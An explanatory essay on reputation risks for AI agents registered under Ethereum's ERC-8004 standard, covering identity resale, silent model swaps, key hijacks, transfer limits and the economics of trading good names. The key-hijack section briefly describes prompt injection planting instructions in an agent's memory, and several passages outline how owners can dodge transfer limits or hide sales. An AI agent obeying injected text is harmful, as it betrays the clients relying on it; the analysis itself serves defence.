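# Identity resale and model swapping behind reputable AI agent identities

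## What a reputable agent identity is, and what can change behind it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan a task, call other software and, increasingly, buy and sell on someone's behalf. An agent that sells services to strangers needs a lasting name so that satisfied clients can find it again and new ones can look up how earlier jobs went. The name may be an account on a marketplace, a web address or an entry in a public register. Clients attach ratings to the name, and these make up the agent's reputation. But the owner can sell the name, the operator can put a different model behind it, or a thief can take the keys that control it. The ratings stay with the name, so they then benefit a system that did not earn them.

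The most fully specified setting for this problem is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft standard that gives agents identifiers and public ratings on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, so no single party can quietly rewrite an old entry. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 agents registered under the standard on three blockchains by 13 May 2026, less than four months after its launch, though only a small fraction of the entries led to a working service. Older reputation systems such as EigenTrust and PowerTrust combine local ratings among computers in a peer-to-peer network into global trust scores. They assume that a participant stays roughly the same over time, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that they do not directly address the replacement of a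 participant's code.

### One agent, seven layers

Tallyman, an invented agent, charges two dollars to compare a supplier's invoice with the contract and flag overcharges. It has 1,900 ratings that average 96 out of 100, and a small importer that has never used it is about to send it a year's invoices. Tallyman consists of at least seven parts, which different people can change at different times, but the importer thinks of it as a single thing.

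| Layer | In Tallyman's case | What the importer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number 4127 in a public registry | The number and the ratings filed under it |
| Owner | Ines Aalto, whose account holds the token for number 4127 | The account, but not the person |
| Operator | A hosting firm that Ines pays to run the software day to day | The firm's account, if Ines has authorised it in the registry |
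| Principal | Aalto Accounts Ltd, which a client could sue | Whatever Ines chooses to disclose |
| Keys | One secret key that controls the token, another that signs Tallyman's answers | That a signature is valid, but not who made it |
| Service address | The web address to which clients send invoices | The address, but not the machine that answers |
| Configuration | The model, prompts, memory, tools and settings | Whatever the operator declares |

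The identity registry in Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard is a blockchain program that keeps a list of agents. Each entry is an NFT, a unique token that one account holds at a time and can transfer to another, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The token points to a registration file, a short document with the agent's name, description and service addresses. Xiong and colleagues liken this file to a passport, but unlike a passport holder, the agent's owner writes the file and can edit it. The standard states that the protocol can prove that a file belongs to an agent's entry, but not that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

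A signing key is a long secret number. Software combines it with a message to compute a signature, and anyone can check that signature against a matching public address without learning the secret. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the key signed the message. Tallyman has two keys because owning an agent and speaking for it are separate powers. Quicknode, a blockchain infrastructure company, advises clients in its documentation to check whether an agent signed a response by using the agent's wallet address, not the owner's.

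Each ERC-8004 rating contains the agent's identifier, the client's address, a score and two free-form tags for what the score measures, such as uptime. An accompanying file can add the task, the tool and a proof of payment. No required field records the model, the instructions or the owner at the time of the job. A reader could work out from the ledger which account held the token when a client left a rating, but not which model the agent was using.

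If Tallyman misses a large overcharge, the importer will want to know who is responsible. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes the legal principal, who remains a human or an institution, from the agent, the model provider and the wallet operator. A registry entry does not link them to one another. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes protocol identity, a lasting identifier on the ledger, from economic identity, a lasting tie to somebody who bears the consequences of misconduct. According to the paper, ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity.

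### The configuration in symbols

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, write an agent as a triple:

A = (M, Σ, P)

M is the language model. Σ is everything the deployer adds to make it a particular agent: the persona, the memory of past work and the standing rules. P is the task protocol, which specifies the job and the format in which it reaches the model. For Tallyman, Σ would include a self-description as a cautious auditor, notes on suppliers that often overbill, and a rule never to approve a charge without a matching contract clause. P would cover how the invoice and contract are laid out and which options the model must choose from.

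A model transition replaces M with another model M′ while Σ and P stay identical, so that A becomes A′ = (M′, Σ, P). Because language models vary from run to run even when unchanged, Kang and colleagues count a difference in behaviour between A and A′ as identity drift only when it exceeds the difference between independent runs of A. They also separate three claims that an operator might make about an agent: that the model performs well, that the persona and memory improve its performance, and that the agent's behaviour persists when the model changes. A client who relies on ratings from before a swap is relying on the third claim, which can be false even when the first two are true.

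The triple leaves out tools and settings such as temperature, which governs how random a model's output is, though a change in either can alter an agent's behavior. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which data policies an agent has agreed to, includes both in the fingerprint attached to each agreement. It does so because a later instance under the same agent identifier may run a different model with different tools, a reason that applies equally to ratings. For example, an agent might record that it understands a ban on "aggregation" of data, and a fine-tuned variant that succeeds it might inherit the agreement but interpret the word differently.

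Kang and colleagues' triple also leaves out the owner, O, and whoever holds the keys, K. The full arrangement behind an identifier at time t is then (O, K, M, Σ, P), with each part as it stood at t. Suppose Tallyman's ratings r₁, r₂, … , rₙ date from times t₁, t₂, … , tₙ. Each is evidence about the arrangement at its own date, but the average of 96 combines them under number 4127 and drops the dates. For the importer, the average is a good guide to how today's arrangement will behave only so far as that arrangement resembles the ones that earned the ratings.

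Researchers disagree on whether an agent with a new model is still "the same agent." Kang and colleagues count the model as one of the agent's three parts. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) instead places identity in an agent's declared properties and commitments, keeps memory and a "body" of policies and procedures as separate components, and treats the model as a replaceable supplier of reasoning. It also sets aside cryptographic identity and any proof that two runs belong to the same principal. Both views seem defensible, and the importer doesn't need to choose between them. A rating is evidence about conduct, and the model strongly affects conduct whether or not it counts as part of the agent.

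### Three ways to spend someone else's reputation

The simplest case is **identity resale**. Ines sells number 4127 to a buyer, who pays because 1,900 good ratings bring in work. O changes, and so does K, since the token moves to an account whose key the buyer holds. The configuration may or may not change, since the buyer may acquire the software along with the name, or only the name. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal for tokens that nobody can transfer, says reputation should not be something its earner can sell "to a successor that did not earn it". The importer can see only a transfer between two accounts, which looks the same as Ines moving the token to a new account of her own. Ines could also sell the identity without moving the token, by handing over the key or selling the company that holds it, and the registry would not record the sale. On a marketplace with ordinary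 accounts, a sale may require only passing on a password.

In a **silent model swap**, the owner and the keys stay the same, but Ines or the hosting firm replaces M with a cheaper model and tells no one. Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*, imagines an agent with a score of 800 that earns $2,000 for each security audit. Its owner moves it to a weaker model, the score stays at 800, and the client finds out when an audit misses a serious bug. The case is hypothetical, but such a swap requires nothing unusual. The importer in Tallyman's case would see the same score, the same address and valid signatures. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes the resulting complaint as "it got worse overnight" and claims that no current protocol can detect the change. Even an investigator with legal powers starts at a disadvantage. In the system that *Who Owns This Agent?*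 (2026) describes, an outside authority can interact with the agent but cannot see its calls to the model, while the company that hosts the model sees those calls but not what the agent does in the world.

Σ and P can change by the same route. An operator could keep the model and add one line to the prompt that tells Tallyman to be lenient with a certain supplier. This edit is easy to make, and a test that identifies the model would not catch it. The change can also start with a vendor, who can update a model without changing the product name. Ines may then know no more about the change than her clients do. Kang and colleagues cite work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial changes in behaviour between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

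In a **key hijack**, someone takes the keys without the owner's consent. With the key to Tallyman's wallet, the thief can sign answers in Tallyman's name. With Ines's own key, the thief can edit the registration file so that invoices go to another server, or transfer the token. Ines remains the rightful owner throughout, and the owner on record until the token moves. The importer sees valid signatures and perhaps an edit to the file that resembles routine maintenance. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, stress that an attacker can steal an agent's credentials or abuse its tools without changing the underlying model, so checking that the right model is running gives no protection. They also mention prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. This is a borderline case because the attacker exploits Tallyman's good name without taking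 any key. If the planted text ends up in the agent's memory, Σ has changed as well.

A buyer can combine the routes by swapping the model the day after the purchase, but sales and swaps call for different safeguards. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification tells the AI systems themselves apart, as lasting units with stable goals. If Ines sells Tallyman with its software untouched, the thin link breaks even though the system is still the one that earned the ratings. If she keeps the name and replaces the model, the thin link holds but the system is new. A law that tied every agent to a named person would therefore expose many sales but miss nearly all swaps.

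### Fake reviews and fresh names

Two better-known abuses are close neighbours of these. In the first, an owner invents the ratings, usually through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many clients. The practice appears to be very common: Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as showing coordinated behaviour of this kind. But a fake record was never true of anyone. Tallyman's 1,900 ratings are honest reports by real clients about real work, and a filter that removed every false review would leave them standing after a sale or a swap. (A seller can of course fake a record first and sell it afterwards, in which case the buyer may be a victim too.)

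In the second, which economists call whitewashing, an agent cheats, drops its ruined name and returns under a clean one. Gatta and colleagues describe reputation as having two dimensions, how good the score is and how much evidence supports it, and an agent that restarts under a new name loses both. The buyer of Tallyman, by contrast, starts with a score of 96 and 1,900 ratings behind it. Someone who has just ruined one name could buy an established one to avoid the slow rebuilding that whitewashing requires. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) likewise lists easy replacement of identities, model updates and Sybil feedback as separate things that make an agent's past conduct constrain it less.

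### When a change does harm

Most changes behind an identifier have innocent explanations. Ines may want to sell her business and retire, and a buyer who keeps the software, the hosting firm and the standards gives clients what they had before. Firms are often sold along with their trade names. Model changes are even more ordinary. Kang and colleagues count upgrades, retirements of old models and swaps to save money among the routine events of running an agent, and an operator might eventually have to change models because the old one is no longer available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes such changes will happen and asks developers to signal the material ones, so that deployers can have the agent's credentials rechecked.

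Clients are harmed only when the record no longer predicts the agent's conduct and they don't know it. If Ines announces a weaker model at half the price, the importer can discount the old ratings and decide whether the deal is worth it. If she says nothing but the new model does the job equally well, the ratings are still accurate. This is plausible, since one of the three model pairings that Kang and colleagues tested showed no measurable difference in how often the agent followed the rules. The importer is harmed when Ines says nothing and the work gets worse, either overall or for the particular kind of invoice the importer sends. An improvement on average could easily hide the second kind of decline.

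Sales and thefts cause problems that ratings of past work do not measure. After a sale, the work may be as good as before, but the party who would compensate the importer for a mistake is now an unknown account holder in another country. A theft wrongs Ines even if the thief runs the service well.

The importer can suffer the same harm even if Ines acts in good faith. According to Kang and colleagues, operators typically load the old persona, memory and rules onto the new model and assume that the agent will behave as before. Ines could do this and sincerely believe that Tallyman is the same agent, but the importer would be relying on a rating that describes a system Ines switched off in the spring.

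## What agent identity standards say about sale, updates and keys

To notice a sale, a swap or a theft, the importer depends first on the records the registry keeps. ERC-8004 is still a draft and has changed more than once, so a rule in one version may be missing from another.

In the first draft of Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard, from August 2025, each agent had a number, a web domain and a controlling address. NFT ownership appeared only in a list of possible future directions. Whoever held the controlling address could replace it with someone else's and keep the number, so an agent could already be sold, although no marketplace could handle the sale. A later draft, which Ethereum still hosts and which includes a sample rating from September 2025, made each agent a transferable ERC-721 token. The version that went live on the main network in January 2026 keeps the token but changes the rating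 format and adds a rule for transfers. ChaosChain's third-party *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* dates the new rating format to that January version.

| Rule | First draft, August 2025 | September 2025 draft | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agent | Holder of the listed address | Holder of the token | Holder of the token |
| How control moves | The holder replaces the address | Token transfer | Token transfer |
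| Form of a rating | Optional whole number in the client's own file | Score from 0 to 100 | Positive or negative number with up to 18 decimal places |
| Who may rate | Clients the agent has authorised | Clients with a signed authorisation from the owner or operator | Any account except the owner's and operators' |
| Agent's wallet after a transfer | No separate wallet | No rule | Erased |
| Required model or prompt field | None | None | None |

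The change in who may rate an agent affects what happens after a sale. Under the September draft, a client needed a signed authorisation from the agent's owner or operator before leaving a rating. A buyer of Tallyman could have kept its score at 96 by withholding authorisation from anyone likely to complain. But the authorisation also contained the signer's address, so each rating gave some evidence of who controlled the agent at the time. In the current contracts, according to Xiong and colleagues, an account can rate an agent without ever having dealt with it. The buyer can no longer block complaints, but ratings also no longer include that evidence of who controlled the agent.

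### Tallyman in the registry

Ines registers Tallyman by calling the registration function. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, the contract then creates token 4127 in her account and logs the token's number, its owner and the address of the registration file. It also records her account as the agent's wallet, the address that signs Tallyman's answers and receives its payments. She can leave the file's address blank and add it later.

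Clients then file ratings under number 4127. The registry marks any that a client later revokes, but it does not store their dates. Outside software can recover the dates from the blockchain's event log, but other programs on the blockchain cannot read that log. What such a program can do is ask the registry for an average:

S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

Here v₁ to vₖ are the unrevoked ratings from the clients and under the tags that the program chooses. The program cannot choose the period or the owner, so a marketplace contract that admits only agents with a score above 90 has no direct way to ignore ratings from before a sale.

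When Ines sells Tallyman, the log records the transfer and the registry erases the agent's wallet. Quicknode explains that this keeps the new owner from inheriting the previous operator's signing authority by accident. The rule mainly protects the buyer from Ines, who could otherwise go on collecting payments and signing answers in Tallyman's name. It does little to protect clients from the buyer, who can register a new wallet with one transaction and a signature from that wallet. Until then, Tallyman has no authorised signer, and Quicknode advises clients to treat any answer that appears to be signed by it as unverified. Once the buyer has registered a wallet, which could be before the next day, an importer looking for an agent sees a working wallet and Tallyman's 1,900 ratings.

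The ratings are designed to stay with the identity after a sale, and Quicknode gives this as the main reason for choosing ERC-721. If the buyer does poor work and the next 100 clients give an average rating of 40, the overall average falls from 96 to 93.2, which few clients would take as a warning. The ban on rating one's own agent covers only the current owner and operators, so Ines could add a rating herself the day after the sale.

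Some entries can become false once an agent is sold. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists the standard's tags, including "ownerVerified", which means that the agent's owner also owns the service address. A "true" recorded before the sale described Ines, but it stays in Tallyman's record. Another tag holds cumulative revenue, which the guide recommends as evidence that an agent is battle-tested. That figure cannot fall, so the buyer inherits all of Ines's earnings as proof of experience.

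Websites that display scores could give less weight to older entries, since each site chooses its own formula. Quicknode's explorer counts a rating if the client has not revoked it, its value is between 0 and 100, and its main tag suits a quality score. These conditions do not take into account who owned the agent when the client rated it.

The buyer can now give Tallyman a new registration file, with a new description and a new service address. If the buyer changes the file's address in the registry to do this, the log records the file's new address and the account that set it. The log also keeps the file's old addresses, so an observer can trace the agent's history and see an abrupt change shortly after a transfer.

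But if the file sits on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can edit the text without touching the registry, so the log won't record the change. Xiong and colleagues found files at secure web addresses for 27 per cent of agents on Base, one of the three blockchains they studied. Quicknode recommends storage systems such as IPFS, which compute a file's address from its contents, so an edited file needs a new address and therefore a new log entry. A client could also keep a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and compare it with the current file's hash before each job. Web hosting also matters after a sale, because Ines's server keeps supplying the official description of the agent she sold until the buyer changes the address.

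Neither precaution reveals a model swap, which leaves the file exactly as it was.

A stolen signing key is the lesser problem, because Ines can cancel the agent's wallet and authorise another without moving the token or the ratings. This is largely why there are two addresses. The running software needs ready access to a key, while the owner's key can stay in safer storage or require several people to sign.

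A thief with the owner's key can do whatever Ines can. If the thief transfers the token, the log looks the same as it would after a sale, and the registry erases the wallet until the thief sets a new one. If the thief replaces only the wallet, payments go to the thief and the log shows no transfer. Ines and the thief then both hold the key, and each can reverse the other's changes until one of them moves the token to an account the other can't control. None of the registry functions that ChaosChain lists lets a former owner undo a transfer, and the ratings stay with whoever holds the token.

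### Declaring the model is optional

Secret Network's *What ERC-8004 stores* lists the fields of the current registration file: name, description, image, services, support for a payment protocol called x402, registrations on other chains and supported trust methods. No field records the model or the prompt. A service entry can include a version number, but in the September 2025 draft's examples the number is the version of the communication protocol.

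An owner can volunteer the information, since the registry also lets each agent store extra labelled entries on the blockchain. Brickken, a platform that registers agents for its customers, offers a shortcut for entering the AI model's name. But the owner writes this entry, and the registry doesn't check it. Quicknode describes the registry automatically erasing only the wallet after a sale, so the seller's model name would presumably stay until the buyer changed it.

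Gong argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Of these, ERC-8004 stores the wallet and the ratings on the blockchain. The service address is in a file that the owner can edit, and the owner chooses what to disclose about the operator, version and permitted tasks.

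Tiago Merlini Ferrão, a developer who runs agents under the standard, tried to narrow this gap in a companion draft posted in May 2026. He points out that ERC-8004 has no mechanism to verify that a running agent follows its declared manifest, the file that describes how it should behave. Under his proposal, the agent's software would add an entry to a public log after each significant action, including a hash of the agent's identifier, model, provider, declared data sources and rules for dealing with other agents. If Ines registered Tallyman with one model and later entered another in the manifest, the hash would change, and clients could see this without access to the system.

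This would catch an operator who updates the manifest honestly without telling clients, but probably not one who meant to deceive them, because the agent's own software writes the log. Ferrão acknowledges that an agent could record the correct hashes and leave other actions out of the log. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt or the memory, so an edit to either would not change it. A vendor's update wouldn't change it either if "model" means only a product name. Ferrão preferred hashes to hardware attestation because he expects most people running these agents to lack the necessary hardware. ERC-8004 assigns stronger checks to its Validation Registry, but as of May 2026 Xiong and colleagues had not found that registry running on any of the three blockchains they studied.

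### What a buyer receives

An ERC-8004 sale transfers an identity number and its ratings, but not the agent's software. The buyer may therefore have a name that clients trust but no software that can do the work, such as auditing an invoice. Three other Ethereum proposals treat the transfer differently.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ERC-7857*, want the buyer to receive the whole agent. They regard its private data, including the model, the memory and the character definition, as the agent itself and often the main purpose of the purchase. An ordinary NFT is a poor fit because its data is usually public, while this data must stay secret from everyone except the owner. Their token therefore stores only hashes of encrypted files, and a sale takes four steps:

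1. A program called a prover decrypts the seller's data and encrypts it again under a new key.
2. The prover encrypts that new key with the buyer's public key, so that the buyer can open it.
3. The buyer, or an assistant acting for the buyer, signs the old and new hashes to confirm that the new files are available.
4. A contract on the blockchain checks the proof and the signature before the token changes hands.

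The prover can run inside trusted hardware or produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. With the zero-knowledge method, the prover knows the new key, so it can read the data until the next re-encryption. The sample code in the draft accepts only the hardware method so far.

If Ines sold Tallyman this way, the buyer would get the token, Tallyman's notes on suppliers and its rule about contract clauses, but not the model if Tallyman rents it from a commercial provider. The proof would show that certain data reached the buyer, but not that Tallyman had used this data to serve the 1,900 clients, or that Ines had deleted her own copy. The buyer could also replace everything the next day. ERC-7857 makes it possible to sell an agent intact, which is valuable to an honest buyer, but it does not assure clients that the buyer will keep the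 agent unchanged.

The draft also includes a cloning function that copies the data to a second token while the first owner keeps the original. In ERC-8170, a copy starts without its parent's ratings. Nobody can then acquire a good score by acquiring a copy, but clients may underrate the copy. A copy of Tallyman could have exactly the configuration that earned 96 and still look untested. Underrating a copy seems better than overrating it, because the copy can earn its own ratings, while a client who trusts an undeserved score may lose money before learning the truth. Starting copies without ratings doesn't help Ines if she wants to retire and pass on the name.

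In ERC-8181 the agent holds its own token, so on paper Ines has nothing to sell. But someone must still run the computer that stores the agent's key. Unless special hardware hides the key from that person, they can sell the identity by copying the key or handing over the whole machine, and the registry does not record the sale.

### When the identity follows another token

The owner listed in the ERC-8004 registry may not be the person who controls the agent. The Ethereum proposal *ERC-8217* lets an agent's identity belong to another token, called the master NFT, and whoever holds that NFT controls the agent. The master NFT is typically a character from a collection that people were already trading before the character had an agent.

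The link uses an extra entry in the ERC-8004 registry, with the reserved label "agent-binding", that contains the address of a binding contract. A client looks up the agent's number in that contract to find which token the agent belongs to. The link is permanent, so the client needs to check it only once. When the master NFT is transferred, its new owner automatically gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record never changes.

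Suppose Ines had bound Tallyman to a cartoon goblin token and then sold the goblin. The ERC-8004 registry would show no transfer, because Tallyman's own token would not have moved. The old wallet would probably stay on record too, since the registry erases it only when that token moves. ERC-8217 leaves the rules of control to the binding contract, which could cancel the old wallet but doesn't have to. An importer who checked only the ERC-8004 log would miss the sale, which is visible in the goblin's transfer history, and conclude that Tallyman had never changed hands.

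ERC-8217 also permits bindings to an account or to another contract's owner or administrator, so a client may have to follow a chain of control across several contracts. Similar arrangements already exist on Base, where Xiong and colleagues found that a contract belonging to a project called UniAgent held 1,243 agent tokens to link the agents to other assets. The registry lists that contract as the owner of each of these agents.

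The proposal also defines a binding hash, a single fingerprint for the bound object, and suggests that reputation systems could file ratings under it. An agent with several registrations could then have one record. But the record would stay with the object when it was sold, so a collector who bought the goblin for its picture would also acquire an auditor's reputation.

### The case for letting identities move

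Quicknode says that the standard did not use soulbound tokens, which cannot leave the account that receives them, because agents sometimes change owners legitimately. A team may hand over an agent it no longer wants to run, or one company may acquire another and take over its agents. Existing wallets and marketplaces could also already display and transfer ERC-721 tokens. ENS, Ethereum's system of readable names, had set a precedent by making its names transferable ERC-721 tokens.

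A more mundane reason for allowing transfers is that platforms use them to hand tokens over to customers. The registration function gives the new token to whichever account calls it, so a platform that registers agents for its customers owns the tokens at first. Brickken has a command that moves the token from its custody to the customer's wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 tokens to an account associated with a platform called Nookplot, which passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses. A complete ban on transfers would prevent platforms from signing up customers this way.

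The third reason to allow transfers is that an owner's key may be exposed. If Ines suspects that someone has seen her owner's key, she can move Tallyman's token to a new account. If the token were soulbound, and so couldn't be moved, she would have to leave it where the intruder could use it or abandon it and its 1,900 ratings.

These reasons do not all support the same rule. A platform usually hands over a token soon after registration, when there are few ratings to sell, so a ban that took effect with the first rating would hardly interfere with the handover. A company could keep its soulbound token through an acquisition if the buyer purchased the whole company, including the account, although the buyer might worry about former employees who still had the key. A compromised key is harder to deal with, because it can happen at any time and the natural remedy is to transfer the token. The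 separate agent wallet helps if the most exposed key is compromised, but not if the owner's key is.

### Soulbound tokens and the sale of keys

RNWY, a company that sells soulbound (non-transferable) identities for agents, objects to ratings that pass to a buyer. It proposes that agents hold its token alongside the ERC-8004 token. If the ERC-8004 token were sold, RNWY's token would stay in the seller's account, making the change of owner visible.

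The ERC-8004 log already shows the transfer, but RNWY adds a signal that is easier to notice than a log entry. The signal can be a false alarm, since it would also appear if Ines moved Tallyman to a safer account of her own. If she instead gave the buyer the secret key to the original account, both tokens would stay where they were and no mismatch would arise.

The main objection to soulbound identity in general is that a new person can take over the agent without breaking the ban on transfers, because the token never moves.

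Defenders of soulbound tokens have a good reply, which is that the buyer cannot know whether the seller kept a copy. With an ordinary token, the buyer moves it to a new account and shuts the seller out. A soulbound token has to stay where it is, so the seller could come back a year later, sign answers in Tallyman's name or redirect its payments. Suppose sole control of the reputation is worth V to a buyer, who thinks there is a probability q that the seller will use a copy of the key and cause a loss L. The buyer should pay at most

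V − qL

If V is $20,000, q is 0.3 and L is $20,000, the buyer should pay at most $14,000. The ban has made the identity less valuable to a buyer, so Ines might keep it, though she could still sell it.

This discount depends on the buyer's plans. A buyer who plans to run Tallyman for ten years has a lot to lose if Ines returns, and she could do so at any time in those years. The deduction is much smaller for a buyer who plans to defraud as many clients as possible over a weekend, because both q and L are small over two days. If q is 0.02 and L is $5,000, it is only $100. The risk of a retained copy therefore discourages honest buyers more than it discourages cheats, which is roughly the opposite of what clients would want.

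An owner can also sell control without leaving the buyer in doubt. An Ethereum account can itself be a program with a list of keys that may operate it, and ERC-8004 accepts such accounts. Ines could add the buyer's key to the list and remove her own. The soulbound token would stay at the same address, and the buyer could check on the blockchain that Ines's key no longer worked. A designer could prevent this by allowing soulbound tokens only in accounts with a single fixed key, but the list of keys would also let an honest owner recover from a theft or a lost device without moving the token. It's hard to see how a program could let an owner replace a key for safety but not for a sale, since the blockchain records the same change in both cases.

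Ines could also lease the identity. She would keep the token and the owner's key, point the service address at another operator's server and take a share of the income. That operator would have to trust her only as much as a tenant trusts a landlord.

This suggests that a soulbound token prevents only the open sale of an agent's name on an ordinary NFT marketplace. That probably helps, since picking an established name from a list is easier for a cheat than finding a willing seller and negotiating in private. But the sales that still happen leave less evidence, because a client could see a transferable token move between accounts but can't see a key sent by message.

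ERC-7634 is a compromise between free transfer and none, letting a token's creator limit how many times it can change hands. With a limit of three, Tallyman could go from a registration platform to Ines, from Ines to a safer account, and then to a buyer. The buyer could then neither resell it nor move it after a security scare. The limit counts every transfer, so an owner who changes accounts as a precaution uses up the same allowance as one who sells to a fraudster. If the limit is too low, the last holder faces the problems of a soulbound token, while a high limit leaves room for several sales.

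A seller can also avoid the limit by moving the token once into an account that is itself a program and then selling control of that account repeatedly, because the token's transfer count would stay at one.

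## Economic theory of buying and selling a good name

Since owners can get round most limits on transfer, much depends on who buys a name. Economists have already studied this question for firms. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled good and bad firms whose only asset is their name. Clients can't tell the good firms from the bad, so they judge a firm by its name's record, and they don't see when a name changes owners. Tadelis found that owners trade names in every equilibrium, meaning every state of the market in which each firm does the best it can for itself and clients' beliefs are right on average. He also found that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy the good names.

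Both results depend on what a reputation is. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes trust, which is expecting a seller to do something, from reputation, which is believing a seller to be something. Trust depends on repeated dealings, since a seller who cheats loses later business. It can break down if everyone knows which job will be the last, because the seller then has no later business to lose. A belief that the seller is competent is still useful on the last job. Tadelis's names are valuable because of this kind of belief, so owners trade them whether or not the market has a known end.

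### Why somebody always buys

*Tadelis (2001)* (2016), an online summary of Tadelis's later work, outlines a proof by contradiction that owners trade names. If nobody traded, every record of success would belong to the seller who earned it. Good sellers succeed more often, so clients would take such a record as a sign of a good seller and pay more. A newcomer could then secretly buy a successful name and collect the higher pay, and a retiring owner would accept any price above zero for a name she no longer needs. The two would trade, contradicting the assumption that nobody does.

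Suppose instead that owners trade names, but only good newcomers buy the good ones. Clients would then have good reason to pay well for a good record, and bad newcomers would want that income too. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains why good newcomers can't simply outbid them. Bad newcomers have more to gain from buying a good name because, unlike good newcomers, they can't build a reputation on their own.

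As a rough example, suppose clients pay an extra 50 cents a job to any agent with at least 100 ratings and an average of 90 or more. A good newcomer would qualify on its own after 100 jobs, so buying Tallyman's name would earn it about $50 extra. A poor newcomer, whose work earns ratings of 40, would never qualify on its own. With Tallyman's 1,900 ratings, it could do 228 jobs before the average fell to 90, earning an extra $114. The poor newcomer can bid more because the average of a long record falls so slowly. If clients noticed bad work after 20 jobs, the name would be worth only $10 to the poor newcomer, and the good newcomer would outbid it.

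*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) models a market in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, even though better sellers cannot use the market to set themselves apart. A high price for an agent's token would therefore be evidence of a good record, but would reveal little about the buyer.

### What unseen sales cost honest owners

Suppose that good agents succeed at 90 per cent of jobs and bad ones at 50 per cent, and that a client begins with even odds on which kind it faces. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of a good agent by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten successes in ten jobs raise the odds to 1.8¹⁰, about 357 to 1, so the chance that the agent is good is 99.7 per cent. The client should expect the next job to succeed with probability

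0.997 × 0.9 + 0.003 × 0.5 = 89.9%

Now suppose clients believe that a fifth of the names with such records have been through an unseen sale, and that the buyers are good half the time. If p is the chance that the original agent was good, s the share sold and b the chance that a buyer is good, the chance that the present agent is good becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + sb = 0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 90%

Expected success drops to 85.9 per cent. A client who values a correct invoice check at $2 would now pay up to $1.72 for a check, down from $1.80.

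Owners who never sold anything bear that discount. Their agents still succeed 89.9 per cent of the time, but each owner loses 8 cents a job because clients cannot tell these agents from buyers' agents. A buyer's agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time on average, so its work is worth $1.40. It collects 32 cents more than that, which equals the combined loss of four honest owners. Clients break even on average across all agents, but overpay on average when they hire one with a bought name.

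A longer record doesn't help much. If Tallyman had a thousand straight successes, p would be almost 100 per cent, but p′ would still be only 90 per cent, because the whole record might predate a sale. Only jobs that clients know to be recent can raise p′.

Mailath and Samuelson, in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (1998), studied which names competent and inept firms prefer to buy. In their model, competent firms can choose high or low quality, while inept firms can produce only low quality. A competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept newcomers find it profitable either to buy a high reputation and run it down, or to buy a low one.

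The numbers above may explain why. One success raises clients' confidence that an agent is good from 50 to 64 per cent, and its expected success rate from 70 to about 76 per cent. After ten successes and no failures, another success raises the expected rate by only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so a competent buyer can add little to a perfect name. An inept buyer of that name could fail twice in a row, and clients who suspected no sale would still be 93 per cent sure the agent was good. On this view, the importer should worry most about the sale of the best names, including one like Tallyman's.

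### The case for keeping sales hidden

Tadelis nevertheless found a social benefit in secret sales. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, he finds that a market for reputations gives owners who are about to retire as strong an incentive to maintain quality as young owners have. If Ines plans to stop in June and cannot sell her reputation, it gives her no reason to pay for a good model in May. If she can sell it, a bad month lowers the price, so she keeps up the quality until the end.

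The benefit depends on clients not seeing the sale. In the worked example, clients who saw that a name had just been sold, and who thought its buyer as likely to be bad as good, would expect 70 per cent success, the same as from a brand-new agent. Nobody would pay for the old name, so Ines would lose her reason to make an effort in May. Tadelis concludes that the market can collapse if ownership changes become public, and that society can be worse off as a result.

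But hidden trade can also weaken incentives. In the two-period version that *Tadelis (2001)* sets out, a share γ of sellers is good and succeeds with probability P. The rest are opportunists, who succeed only as far as they make a costly effort. Clients pay in advance, and they pay a premium for a name with a past success over a new name. If opportunists make no effort, and good and bad newcomers are equally likely to buy a name, the premium is

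- without trade: 2(1 − γ)P / (2 − γP)
- with hidden trade: (1 − γ)P / (2 − 2γP)

The premium makes effort worthwhile, and hidden trade lowers it whenever P is less than 2/(3γ), which is always the case if half the sellers are good. With P at 0.9, the premium then falls from 58 to 41 per cent of the value of a successful job. If nine sellers in ten are good, it rises from 15 to 24 per cent, because most newcomers have then bought a name, so one without a record looks suspect. Hidden trade therefore gives retiring owners an incentive they would otherwise lack, but in a market with many bad sellers it weakens the incentive for everyone still building a name. Agent registries have many fake reviews and dead entries, so they look more like a market with many bad sellers.

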